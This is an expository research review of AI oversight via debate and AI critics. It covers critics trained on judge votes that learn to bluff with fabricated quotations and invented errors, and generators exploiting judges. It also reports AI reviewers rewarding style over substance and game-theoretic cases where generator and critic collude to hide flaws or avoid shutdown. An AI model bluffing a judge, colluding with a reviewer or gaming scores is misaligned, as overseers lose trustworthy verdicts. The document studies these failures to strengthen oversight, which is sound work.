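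### The critic learns to persuade too

The results so far favour training with a critic. But the critic was also learning from the judge's votes, and much of what it learned supports the objection that such training only changes who must be persuaded.

In early runs with no limit on length, the critic's critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, apparently because long answers convinced the judge more easily. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. When the critic wins whatever the generator writes, a correct solution gets no more reward than a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads the critic to hack the judge unless developers restrict the players.

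Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. The standard instructions called it an "Honest Broker", told it to confirm correct solutions, and said that misleading the judge would be a failure. But under the scoring rule, the expected reward for confirming a correct solution is about 0, while objecting and winning just one vote in eight earns 0.125. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It learned the same habits as a critic openly instructed to make the strongest case against the generator. Some of its objections identified real gaps in the reasoning, while others were complaints about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number could be complex.

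Reward overcame bad instructions just as easily in another set of runs, where Kenton and colleagues told the generator to give a convincing wrong answer. It did so at first, and in one case wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. Training brought its peak accuracy back to about the normal level, with or without a critic, and debate again preserved that accuracy better. They suggest that the generator could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending an error. This is encouraging, but they describe the test as mild. The instruction to be wrong was in the prompt, and the reward worked directly against it. A model that had acquired a hidden aim during training might have reasons to give the rewarded answers while keeping that aim.

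The team also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, which easily swayed the judge. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and added bold type and capital letters. When the researchers told both players to mislead this judge, the critic kept making up errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse. But the generator's peak accuracy roughly matched that of ordinary debate with the same weak judge. As in the last column of the invented scores, bluffs can make the verdicts worse while correct work still earns more reward than wrong work.

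A better goal might not have helped the critic much. In a separate test, the researchers kept the solutions fixed and trained only the critic, using the true answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but progress was slow when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change. If bluffing is easier to learn than convincing the judge of the truth, a critic trained on verdicts will probably learn to bluff first.

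Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't regard a lying critic as a failure in itself. The developers discard the critic after training, so its only purpose is to make the reward accurate, and it can do that even if it argues one side whatever the facts, as a lawyer might. They were still unhappy with the critiques they read, which mixed real objections with demands that the judge reject the work for a "catastrophic" and "irrefutable" flaw.

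### Accuracy can rise while verdicts get worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on easier competition problems, using the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Accuracy rose throughout training. Debate did better than training on the judge's verdict alone and worse than training on true answers. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge began to reject more and more correct solutions after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed with the solution at first and denounced it only in the last speech, when the generator could no longer reply.

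These two findings are compatible because training depends on how solutions rank against each other. If a correct solution wins 20% of the votes and a wrong one 5%, the judge is rejecting most correct work, but the generator still wins four times as many votes by being right. Less accurate verdicts are therefore a warning sign, but they don't prove that the generator is getting worse. They would prove a serious problem if anyone planned to use the judge's verdicts to decide which work to accept.

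Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast largely to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, so Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words) to leave room for improvement. When almost every solution is correct, a critic rewarded for rejections has few real mistakes to find and can gain mainly by bluffing. Kenton and colleagues also used harder problems and stronger models, and updated all model parameters.

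Those differences probably matter, but the two teams disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both saw an unconstrained critic come to dominate through persuasion, and Kenton and colleagues got their more stable result only after capping the length of the critic's output. No experiment has varied task difficulty, model and word limit one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. The Qwen results also come from one random seed, and the researchers had worked more on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison.

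### Shorter critiques and a right of reply

The word limit was the most effective remedy. Kenton and colleagues found similar accuracy at limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, although at 150 the critic became more aggressive and could occasionally dominate. The limit applies only to what the judge reads, so the critic could still reason privately at any length.

A tight length limit also excludes some true objections. A critic can point out in one sentence that every lie in a detector's test was prompted, but it needs far more space to explain that three experiments, each reasonable alone, rest on incompatible assumptions about how a model will behave later. The generator may learn that it can get away with flaws of the second kind because the critic has no room to explain them. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off for subtle errors, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton hope that a different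 protocol or better rules for the judge could replace the limit.

Letting the generator rebut the critique helped when the judge had been weakened. Verdicts and accuracy then held up best with a rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither. The rebuttal brought accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached with a critique alone. Early runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from rebuttals. These results suggest that rebuttals sometimes help during training, a question Elasky and colleagues left open after finding them unhelpful for a generator that wasn't being trained.

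The rebuttals were unimpressive. The generator used capitals and accused the critic of bad faith, although the judge returned to the mathematical details. Extra turns also leave less training for the generator's first answer, which is the only part developers intend to keep. With three turns chosen equally often, only about a third of the updates improve that answer.

Other ways of helping the judge worked less well than making no change. When the judge chose between two solutions, the generator learned to exploit it faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. When the generator had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly.

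### Does the critic need training at all?

A fixed critic takes less compute and cannot learn new ways to mislead the judge. But when Kenton and colleagues tried fixed critics in preliminary runs, they found them no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. They concluded that training the critic together with the model it criticizes is essential.

*RLAC* (2025) supports this using reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, a method in which persuasion can't help the critic. The critic names one fact in a biography that is probably false, or one test that a program will probably fail, and an external checker looks up the fact or runs the test. The critic earns a reward only if it finds a real error.

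In the programming experiment, 42.3% of a fixed critic's tests initially exposed real errors. This fell to 33.9% after three rounds, while a trained critic stayed above 39%. The trained critic also led to slightly better programs. With it, 93.3% of solutions passed, compared with 92.1% with the fixed critic, a difference of two problems on the 164-problem benchmark.

The biographies are more informative. Before training, each contained on average 19.6 correct facts and 12.1 wrong ones. Training against a fixed critic changed this to 17.8 correct and 3.8 wrong, and training against a critic that was itself trained changed it to 21.6 correct and 4.8 wrong. The proportion of correct facts was almost the same (82.5% and 81.7%), but the generator facing the fixed critic achieved it partly by stating fewer facts. By the sixteenth round, only about 19% of the facts that the fixed critic flagged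 were wrong, compared with about 40% for the trained critic. Roughly 17% of all the facts from the generator facing the fixed critic were wrong by the end, so flagging facts at random would have worked almost as well. The fixed critic had stopped being useful, though only after the generator had removed more than two thirds of its errors.

The external checker was essential. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell slightly below its starting level. A critic needs to be trained with a checker that persuasive arguments can't sway, and no such checker exists for many claims in an alignment proposal.

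A third experiment points the other way. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found that adding a critic helped but optimising it made almost no difference. The group didn't train any models. For each question it collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longer debates, 20 replies to each critique. It imitated training by picking whichever outputs did best with the judge. If the solutions are ranked from worst to best, picking the best of n random draws selects the one with rank k out of N with probability

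(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected in a single draw and about an 18% chance when the judge picks the best of ten draws. The researchers could increase the number of draws, n, for the generator, the critic or both, and see which mattered.

One study tested 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters and a weaker Qwen model as judge. Without a critic, selecting the programs that the judge rated highest reduced accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this. Selecting the critiques that hurt the generator most added essentially nothing on any of the three tasks. Replies improved accuracy on programs and puzzles but reduced it on proofs, where giving the generator more time to think worked better than debate.

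Arcadia Alignment calls the result on critics inconclusive. There were too few questions to detect a small benefit, and the generator had little room left to improve once there was a critic. In a follow-up comparison in the comments, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique helped little, except in programming debates with replies. A developer who can generate ten critiques may therefore do better to average the scores over all of them than to pick the most damaging one.

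One of the printed examples shows that selecting for a judge's reaction can favor a critique that is itself wrong. A program had to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a small network. For three points in a line, starting in the middle, the answer is 5, because the first step reaches one end and reaching the other takes four more steps on average. The program's formula gave 6. A weak critique also calculated 6 and missed the error, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A strong critique claimed that the correct answer was 4 and that the formula was broken, and the judge put the chance at 0%. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The critic did choose an input on which the program fails, but its own answer was also wrong, and the same critique would have rejected a program that correctly gave 5.

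Differences in method probably explain most of the disagreement about fixed critics. Picking the best of 20 existing answers can only favour tricks the generator already uses. Thousands of training updates can produce new tricks and spread them across every question, as happened with the imaginary reviews. A fixed critic may therefore work under light selection but become less effective over long training. Arcadia Alignment notes this limitation. It adds that its debaters worked without hidden reasoning, so even its strongest critics often made several false accusations before reaching a real flaw.

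### Where persuasion goes in each case

With a fixed critic, the objection is largely right in the long run. The generator first fixes the errors the critic can find, which may improve the work, and then has more to gain from errors the critic can't find. The biographies suggest that developers can detect this change by checking a sample of the critic's complaints, and stop training when those complaints are no more accurate than complaints about random passages. This requires someone or something able to check complaints, but checking a sample is much less work than judging every proposal.

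When the critic is trained alongside the generator, the objection is only partly right. In mathematics, the generator's work improved, but much of the effort to persuade the judge shifted from the generator to the critic. Developers can tolerate this as long as the critic's bluffs do less damage to sound work than its real criticism does to flawed work. Being able to check a calculation helps protect the judge from bluffs, but that protection is much weaker when the judge can't check whether a method will work on a future model. Kenton and colleagues expect plausible but unsound arguments to be harder to recognise in subjects of that kind.

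The remaining case is a critic that only advises raters. If their ratings then train the generator, the critic's advice is part of the reward, and the generator is optimized against J(x, C(x)) just as if the critic had given the score. Even without training, repeated attempts create some of the same pressure. Suppose a rater with a critic's help approves 10% of flawed proposals, and a developer keeps asking for new versions until one passes. If every version is flawed, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Developers can limit this by counting the attempts and by reserving one critic for the final review and never using it in training. That critic shouldn't be one that learned to win debates, because a critic may lie to the judge during debate training, and the person it advises in the final review intends to believe it.

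## Can the AI that writes a proposal and the AI that reviews it end up on the same side?

A critic that developers hold back for the final review helps only if it still objects to flawed work. When such a critic stays silent, people often call it collusion, a word that covers three problems with different causes.

In deliberate cooperation, the generator and the critic each act to get a flawed proposal approved, and each counts on the other to do so. This requires intent, at least in the sense that each model changes what it writes to serve a shared aim. Mutual leniency requires no intent, because both models receive more reward when reviews go smoothly, so training makes the critic milder and lets more of the generator's flaws through. With a shared blind spot, the critic looks for flaws as well as it can but makes the same mistake as the generator and finds nothing wrong.

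The lie-detector proposal could pass review in any of these ways, and the rater would see the same clean review each time. The generator might leave out unprompted lies because it expects the critic not to object. The critic might withhold the objection because it has learned that raters dislike objections they can't settle. Or both models might have learned from hundreds of papers that test detectors only on prompted lies, so neither objects to doing the same.

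A reward that looks sensible can train a critic to be lenient. Suppose a developer gives the critic one point whenever the rater agrees with its verdict, and half of all proposals are flawed. Raters agree with 90% of approvals, whether or not the proposal is sound, but only 60% of objections, because an objection gives them more to check. A critic that judges every proposal correctly earns an average of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75 points, while one that approves everything earns 0.9. A developer can watch for this drift by adding proposals with known flaws and tracking how often the critic objects to them during training.

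### What opposed rewards prevent

Kenton and colleagues' opposed rewards, r for the generator and 1 − r for the critic, leave no motive for cooperation within a single game. If a silent critic lets a flawed proposal through with r = 0.9, the critic gets only 0.1 and could earn more by objecting. No deal can make both better off, because the two rewards always add up to 1. If both received r, both would gain from the critic's silence. (The runs in which both players had instructions to mislead the judge kept the opposed rewards, so they didn't test what happens when the players gain together.)

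Playing many games doesn't change this by itself. Over 100 games the two models still share 100 points, and taking turns winning leaves each with the same average. Both can gain only if something besides the division of points matters to them. Suppose the developer replaces both models once raters become dissatisfied. If harsh reviews cause this after 100 games, each model earns about 50 points, whereas if gentle reviews delay it until game 200, each earns about 100, even though every game still divides a single point.

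The models might also care more about some proposals than others. Suppose the generator cares three times as much about proposal A as about proposal B, and the critic cares three times as much about B as about A. If they split the point evenly on each proposal, each gets 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2. If the critic instead lets A through and the generator gives up on B, each gets 3.

Training that rewards each game separately doesn't directly teach such trades, because a model that gives up a game scores badly on it. To make these trades, the models would need aims that extend beyond a single game, and a scoring rule can't guarantee that they have none. In experiments, language models have been able to coordinate without their overseers noticing, so developers can't assume that the models lack this ability.

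### Drexler's case for many different systems

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that designers can avoid collusion even among systems far more capable than people. He claims that a group of systems can give trustworthy answers even if none of them is trustworthy, provided the designers make collusion hard enough. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), his later adaptation of the argument, lists six conditions that help collusion and six that disrupt it. The last column here shows how they apply to reviewing proposals.

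| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | In a review |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems take part | Many take part | Use several generators and critics |
| It works even if some systems refuse | One refusal ruins it | Let any single critic take a flaw to the judge |
| The systems share a history and goals | Their histories and goals differ | Train critics separately and reward them for finding flaws |
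| Any two systems can communicate | Information passes through few channels | Give critics the proposal but no contact with its generator |
| They meet repeatedly and see each other's moves | Each makes a single decision and sees little | Start each review from the same saved model, with no memory of earlier ones |
| All of them know these circumstances | They don't | Give each critic only the information its task needs |

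Drexler thinks these measures are practical because developers would want most of them anyway. Competing generators produce better options, and varied critics catch more mistakes. He argues only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him.

When he made the case again in a 2022 post, a commenter gave the standard objection. If 20 systems much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, they will probably find a way to cooperate, and a designer who thinks the set-up prevents this has probably overlooked something. The systems wouldn't need to share goals, because each could predict how the others reason and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. People couldn't join because they can't predict the systems well enough.

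Two systems with different goals may still collude, according to a further exchange in the comments. Suppose both will be shut down if either exposes the other, while silence gives each a 50% chance of eventually getting its way. Each values its own success at 1 and shutdown at 0. If their goals merely differ, each values the other's success at 0, so silence is worth 0.5 to each, which is better than shutdown. If their goals are exact opposites, each values the other's success at −1, so silence is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, no better than shutdown. The first commenter doubted that current training methods could give two systems exactly opposite goals.

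Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, and that general claims about smart entities don't amount to one. The objection does identify a motive for the systems to collude, but most of Drexler's conditions limit their ability to do so. A critic that sees one proposal, remembers no others and can't contact the generator has to guess which flaws to overlook to help it. If the two are copies of the same model, the critic might guess well, and Drexler accepts that for some purposes developers should treat copies as a single source of information.

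The usual pairing of one generator and one critic meets few of his conditions, especially when the same model plays both parts. One reader who found his argument convincing thought it required large groups and careful design, and expected the probability of collusion in an unconstrained two-player game such as debate to approach certainty as systems became more capable. Researchers can't test either prediction until such systems exist, but they can measure how much today's models differ, which also matters when no model intends to collude.

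### The same mistakes from different developers

Counting how often two models agree says little about their mistakes, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly, with unrelated mistakes, would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. An older measure corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

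If the two models in fact matched on 91% of questions, their score would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined the measure to treat two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the models' confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

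The same researchers had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, since better models resemble a capable judge more. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

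This needn't be favouritism, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer has no basis for marking it wrong. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they found only correlations and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards. On the first, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On the second, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

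Random picking is a low baseline for agreement because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two people taking the test would also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. And if the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing a mistake. Such cases make up a larger share of accurate models' recorded mistakes, which could explain part of the trend with accuracy.

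On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on errors by only about two percentage points after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation was associated with an increase of more than 13 points. On the second leaderboard, a shared developer added about seven points and a shared architecture (the model's basic design) about eight, compared with five for accuracy. A developer who replaces a weak critic with a stronger one may therefore find more flaws overall, but the new critic's errors may also be more like the generator's.

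### When another critic adds little

A small calculation shows what shared mistakes do to a panel of critics. Suppose each critic misses 30% of flaws. If their misses are unrelated, three critics all miss a given flaw 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. Now suppose that 20 of those 30 points come from a common blind spot, a set of flaws that none of these critics can see. Each critic also misses 10 points' worth of the other 80, or one in eight. The share of flaws that n critics all miss is then

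0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125ⁿ

| Critics | All miss the flaw, unrelated misses | All miss the flaw, common blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20.0% |

With the shared blind spot, adding a second critic provides almost all the benefit that extra critics can. Unanimous approval is also much weaker evidence that a proposal is sound. Suppose half of all proposals contain one flaw and the critics never object to a sound proposal. After three approvals, the chance that a proposal is flawed is about 3% if the critics miss flaws independently, but about 17% if they share the blind spot. Training the generator on the panel's verdicts could raise the 17% further.

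Kim, Garg and colleagues found a similar floor in a hiring simulation. Up to 20 firms used language models to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each firm interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. (This matches the invented 20% above by coincidence.) Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not all of this agreement was necessarily error.

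Peer review gives a more direct estimate of what a second and third critic add. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with those by the journals' own reviewers. One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the points that a human reviewer had made, and three together raised 46.3%. If the three had been independent, they would have raised about 61% (1 − 0.731³).

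The pattern was similar for the human criticisms that experts rated correct, significant and well supported. One AI reviewer raised 36.3% of these, and three together raised 59.2%. If the reviewers' misses were independent, three would have raised about 74%. If a shared blind spot explained the whole shortfall, it would cover about 35% of these criticisms by the formula above.

That probably overestimates what the models couldn't detect, because each AI reviewer could make at most five points about a paper and may have left out others it noticed. Human reviewers also missed many points, with one human raising only 25.8% of another's. Still, the second and third AI reviewers helped much more here than in the invented example, so adding critics isn't futile.

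### Do higher scores mean better work?

AI reviewers may also share preferences that a generator can satisfy without improving its work. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) studied submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference. Two AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviewers also wrote similar reviews of quite different papers. One built on Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's reviews each appeared for fewer than 1%.

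The AI reviewers' low correlation with human reviewers doesn't show that the AI reviewers were wrong, because human reviewers are inconsistent too. When another conference, NeurIPS, sent papers to two committees, each rejected about half of what the other accepted. Baumann and colleagues reply that different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, while AI reviewers tend to err in the same direction.

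Their rewriting test is better evidence that scores can rise without better research. They had a language model rewrite each paper using an AI review of it, with no new experiments and no human checking, for about 25 cents a paper. Across 60 papers and 24 combinations of instructions, rewriter and reviewer, scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale. The rewriter mostly changed the style, adding cautious words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust". Many of its more substantial additions were interpretations that the results didn't support. OpenAI models did all the rewriting, and scores from OpenAI reviewers tended to rise most, but scores from Anthropic's reviewer rose too.

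In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had AI reviewers assess whole papers written by AI. They took 100 human papers submitted to ICLR and had DeepSeek models write papers from the same keywords. They also prompted a DeepSeek model to act as a panel of reviewers, which accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6. It accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human ones. The average scores were much closer, at 6.21 for the AI-written papers and 5.94 for the human ones. Many papers scored close to 6, so a slight preference changed many decisions.

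Better evidence can't explain this, because the AI papers had no evidence. Running real experiments would have taken too long, so the writing system predicted the results and reported its predictions as findings. The reviewers couldn't have discovered this from the papers, and a human reviewer might have believed the numbers too. But if acceptance is meant to show that a paper is sound, the 78% is a false acceptance rate.

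The AI papers might still have had better ideas or clearer explanations. To check, the researchers took the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead and asked people with graduate training in computer science to choose the better paper without knowing who wrote it. They removed figures and appendices from the human papers so that these wouldn't reveal which paper was which. Two people judged each pair. They chose the human paper in 17 of 30 verdicts, chose the AI paper in 10, and called 3 ties. Thirty verdicts are too few to establish that people preferred the human papers, and only some of the judges had reviewed papers before. But the judges clearly didn't share the AI reviewers' strong preference for the AI papers in these pairs.

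Style probably accounts for much of the gap. When Li, Gu and colleagues had a model polish 40% of the text of human papers while keeping the content, average scores rose from 5.69 to 5.94, almost as much as the original gap between AI and human papers. Some of that increase could be a fair reward for clearer writing. Reviewers built on GPT-4o and Gemini also scored the AI papers higher, by 0.18 and 0.35 points, so the gap wasn't just due to one DeepSeek model recognising another's work.

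The researchers also found that, among the human papers, those whose abstracts used more words such as "risk", "failure" and "limitation" tended to score lower. They didn't change the wording to test whether it caused the lower scores, and papers on such topics may differ in other ways. If the wording did cause them, training a generator on these reviewers' scores would make it less likely to state its proposal's weaknesses plainly, and the rater would lose useful information.

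### Making critics differ

Using critics from several developers is the easiest remedy, and it probably helps somewhat. The three AI reviewers that raised 46.3% of the human criticisms came from different companies. But when Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each from another, 20.9% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Some of this difference arises because human reviewers made almost nine points on average, and longer lists produce more pairs of unrelated points. Each model also reviewed each paper only once, so the study can't separate the benefit of using different companies from the benefit of asking three times.

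Training the critic separately could go further, since the critic would at least not be a copy of the generator, and each would find it harder to predict the other. It might also help the generator learn. In another experiment by Goel and colleagues, stronger models trained on weaker models' answers improved more when the two had initially made different mistakes. They also found that mistakes converged more strongly among models with further training to follow instructions. This suggests that varying the later stages of training might keep critics' mistakes from converging, but the main studies of correlated errors compared existing models and didn't train critics to be different.

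A developer could also reward critics for flaws that others miss. In the invented example, an ordinary critic finds 70 of every 100 flaws, all outside the blind spot. A specialist might find only 40, but with 10 of them inside the blind spot. If every confirmed flaw earns a point, the ordinary critic gets 70 points and the specialist gets 40. If only new flaws count and two ordinary critics have already reported, a third ordinary critic gets about one point and the specialist gets more than ten. Rewarding only new flaws also discourages deliberate cooperation, because any critic can gain by reporting a flaw that the others have agreed to hide.

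Someone has to confirm the new flaws, though, or the developer will be rewarding critics for inventing them. In the peer-review study, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing a human had raised. Experts judged 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of those that did match, but less often rated them highly significant. So unusual criticisms aren't necessarily unreliable. However, these reviewers weren't rewarded for being unusual, and training with such a reward might lower the quality of their criticisms. Flaws that the checker also tends to miss will be the hardest to confirm.

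Of the ways to make critics differ, adding humans has the best evidence. Only 5.1% of pairs of one AI and one human reviewer made the same point, close to the figure for two humans. A person doesn't have to be better than the AI critics to be worth adding. Suppose a human reviewer misses half of the flaws inside the blind spot and half of those outside it. Adding this reviewer to the three critics in the example cuts the share of flaws that everyone misses from 20.2% to 10.1%, which no number of similar AI critics could do.

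The calculation assumes that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the panel's. A generator trained on human approval may have learned what people overlook, so a human critic with the same background as the raters may add less. Reading the AI's review first could also bias a person towards its conclusions, as may have happened in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment. Developers can reduce that risk by having human critics write down their objections before seeing anyone else's.

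## How well do AI reviewers judge research papers and plans?

Journals and conferences usually ask outside specialists to read a paper, list its problems and advise on whether to accept it. Some conference organisers now also have AI models write reviews, and researchers have begun comparing these with human reviews. This is the largest real test so far of AI criticism of long technical arguments.

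Reviewing research papers is in some ways easier than reviewing alignment proposals. A paper reports finished work, so a reviewer can ask whether the results support the claims. An alignment proposal may depend on how a method will work on a model that doesn't exist yet. Most of these papers were also written by people, who hadn't been trained on an AI reviewer's scores. But as with proposals, there is rarely a known correct verdict to check a review against. Researchers mostly compare AI reviews with human reviews, and human reviewers often disagree about the same paper.

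A reviewer has to notice a flaw, judge how much it matters, and let it affect the recommendation. An AI reviewer of the lie-detector proposal might notice that researchers had prompted every lie in the test, list this alongside a missing citation and a badly labelled chart, and recommend approval with minor changes. A study that counted the flaws reviewers mention would count the review as a success. Many studies measure only one of these three abilities, which partly explains why their conclusions seem to conflict.

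### Finding errors

Kim, Yoon and colleagues assessed the quality of each criticism, as well as how much AI reviewers overlap, in their study of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews. They judged whether each one was correct, how important it was on a scale from 0 to 2, and whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

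| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Average importance of correct criticisms | Correct, highly important and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct points tended to matter more. This comparison is demanding because the scientists chose the best human reviewer after rating all the criticisms.

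The scientists often praised AI reviewers for tedious work that people skip, such as reading the code submitted with a paper. GPT-5.2 compared one paper's main equation with its algorithm and code, and found that readers couldn't tell which version the researchers had run. The scientist who rated this criticism admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long.

A common mistake by AI reviewers was to say that something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air pollution for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, although the paper gave an equation for the correction and explained it. Kim, Yoon and colleagues think this happens because an AI reviewer that reads many files has to summarise earlier ones to make room, and loses details. If the generator can reply, it can easily expose these false alarms by pointing to the right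 lines.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, a major conference in the field, gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review for its 2026 meeting one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. Producing all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The system examined five aspects of each paper in turn, could run code and search the web, and criticised its draft review before finalising it.

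The researchers had a model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference, and another model then checked whether the system's reviews pointed them out.

| Kind of error | Found with one simple prompt | Found by the stage for that kind | Found in the final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the mathematics and methods | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Evaluations, such as inadequate tests | 52% | 67% | 75% |
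| Story, including how the paper defines its problem | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Significance, including comparisons with earlier work | 26% | 53% | 45% |

The staged system found more errors of every kind than a single prompt did. It was best at finding technical errors and worst at finding errors about the paper's significance. Significance was the only category in which the final review reported fewer errors than the dedicated stage had found, so the system noticed some of these errors and then left them out. The test didn't measure false alarms. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than a mistake that runs through a whole argument.

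### Reviews that beat paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the result most favourable to AI reviewers. The study used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside specialists to review drafts before authors submit them to journals. The service's reviews are unusually good, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with only the human reviewers' instructions and once with a custom prompt and web access. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI reviews with the 134 human ones.

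GPT-5.5 judged every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. The AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and in the other two the preference changed with the order. King and Worthington also had GPT-5.5 compare the reviews on specific areas, such as methods and use of sources, and it ranked the AI review higher in at least 87% of pairs in each one.

An AI judge may favor reviews written by AI, even if the judge comes from another company, because models from different companies can have similar preferences. To check for this, King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and separately compared reviews of similar length. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage both times. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each without knowing which review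 was which, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases.

The editors hadn't read the manuscripts, and Heng Li (2026) argues in *Is AI review better than human review?* that they therefore couldn't truly evaluate the scientific depth of the reviews. King and Worthington also had GPT-5.5 make its overall ranking from the reviews alone. Someone who reads two reviews but not the paper can tell which is clearer, more specific and more plausible, but not whether either one missed the paper's main flaw, so a reviewer that was merely persuasive could win. In a later check, GPT-5.5 did get the manuscripts, and the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 comparisons, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. That check supplied the missing information but still relied on an AI judge.

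The results of King and Worthington's audit of factual claims are harder to explain by taste. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) of claims in AI reviews written without web access found the claim wrong, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for human reviews. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. The audit therefore measures how accurately the reviewers described the paper, and a complaint about something that specialists consider unimportant would pass.

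This difference may explain why Kim, Yoon and colleagues found AI reviewers less accurate than the best human ones. The scientists in their study could also use their knowledge of the field to mark a criticism wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 is also newer than the models in that study.

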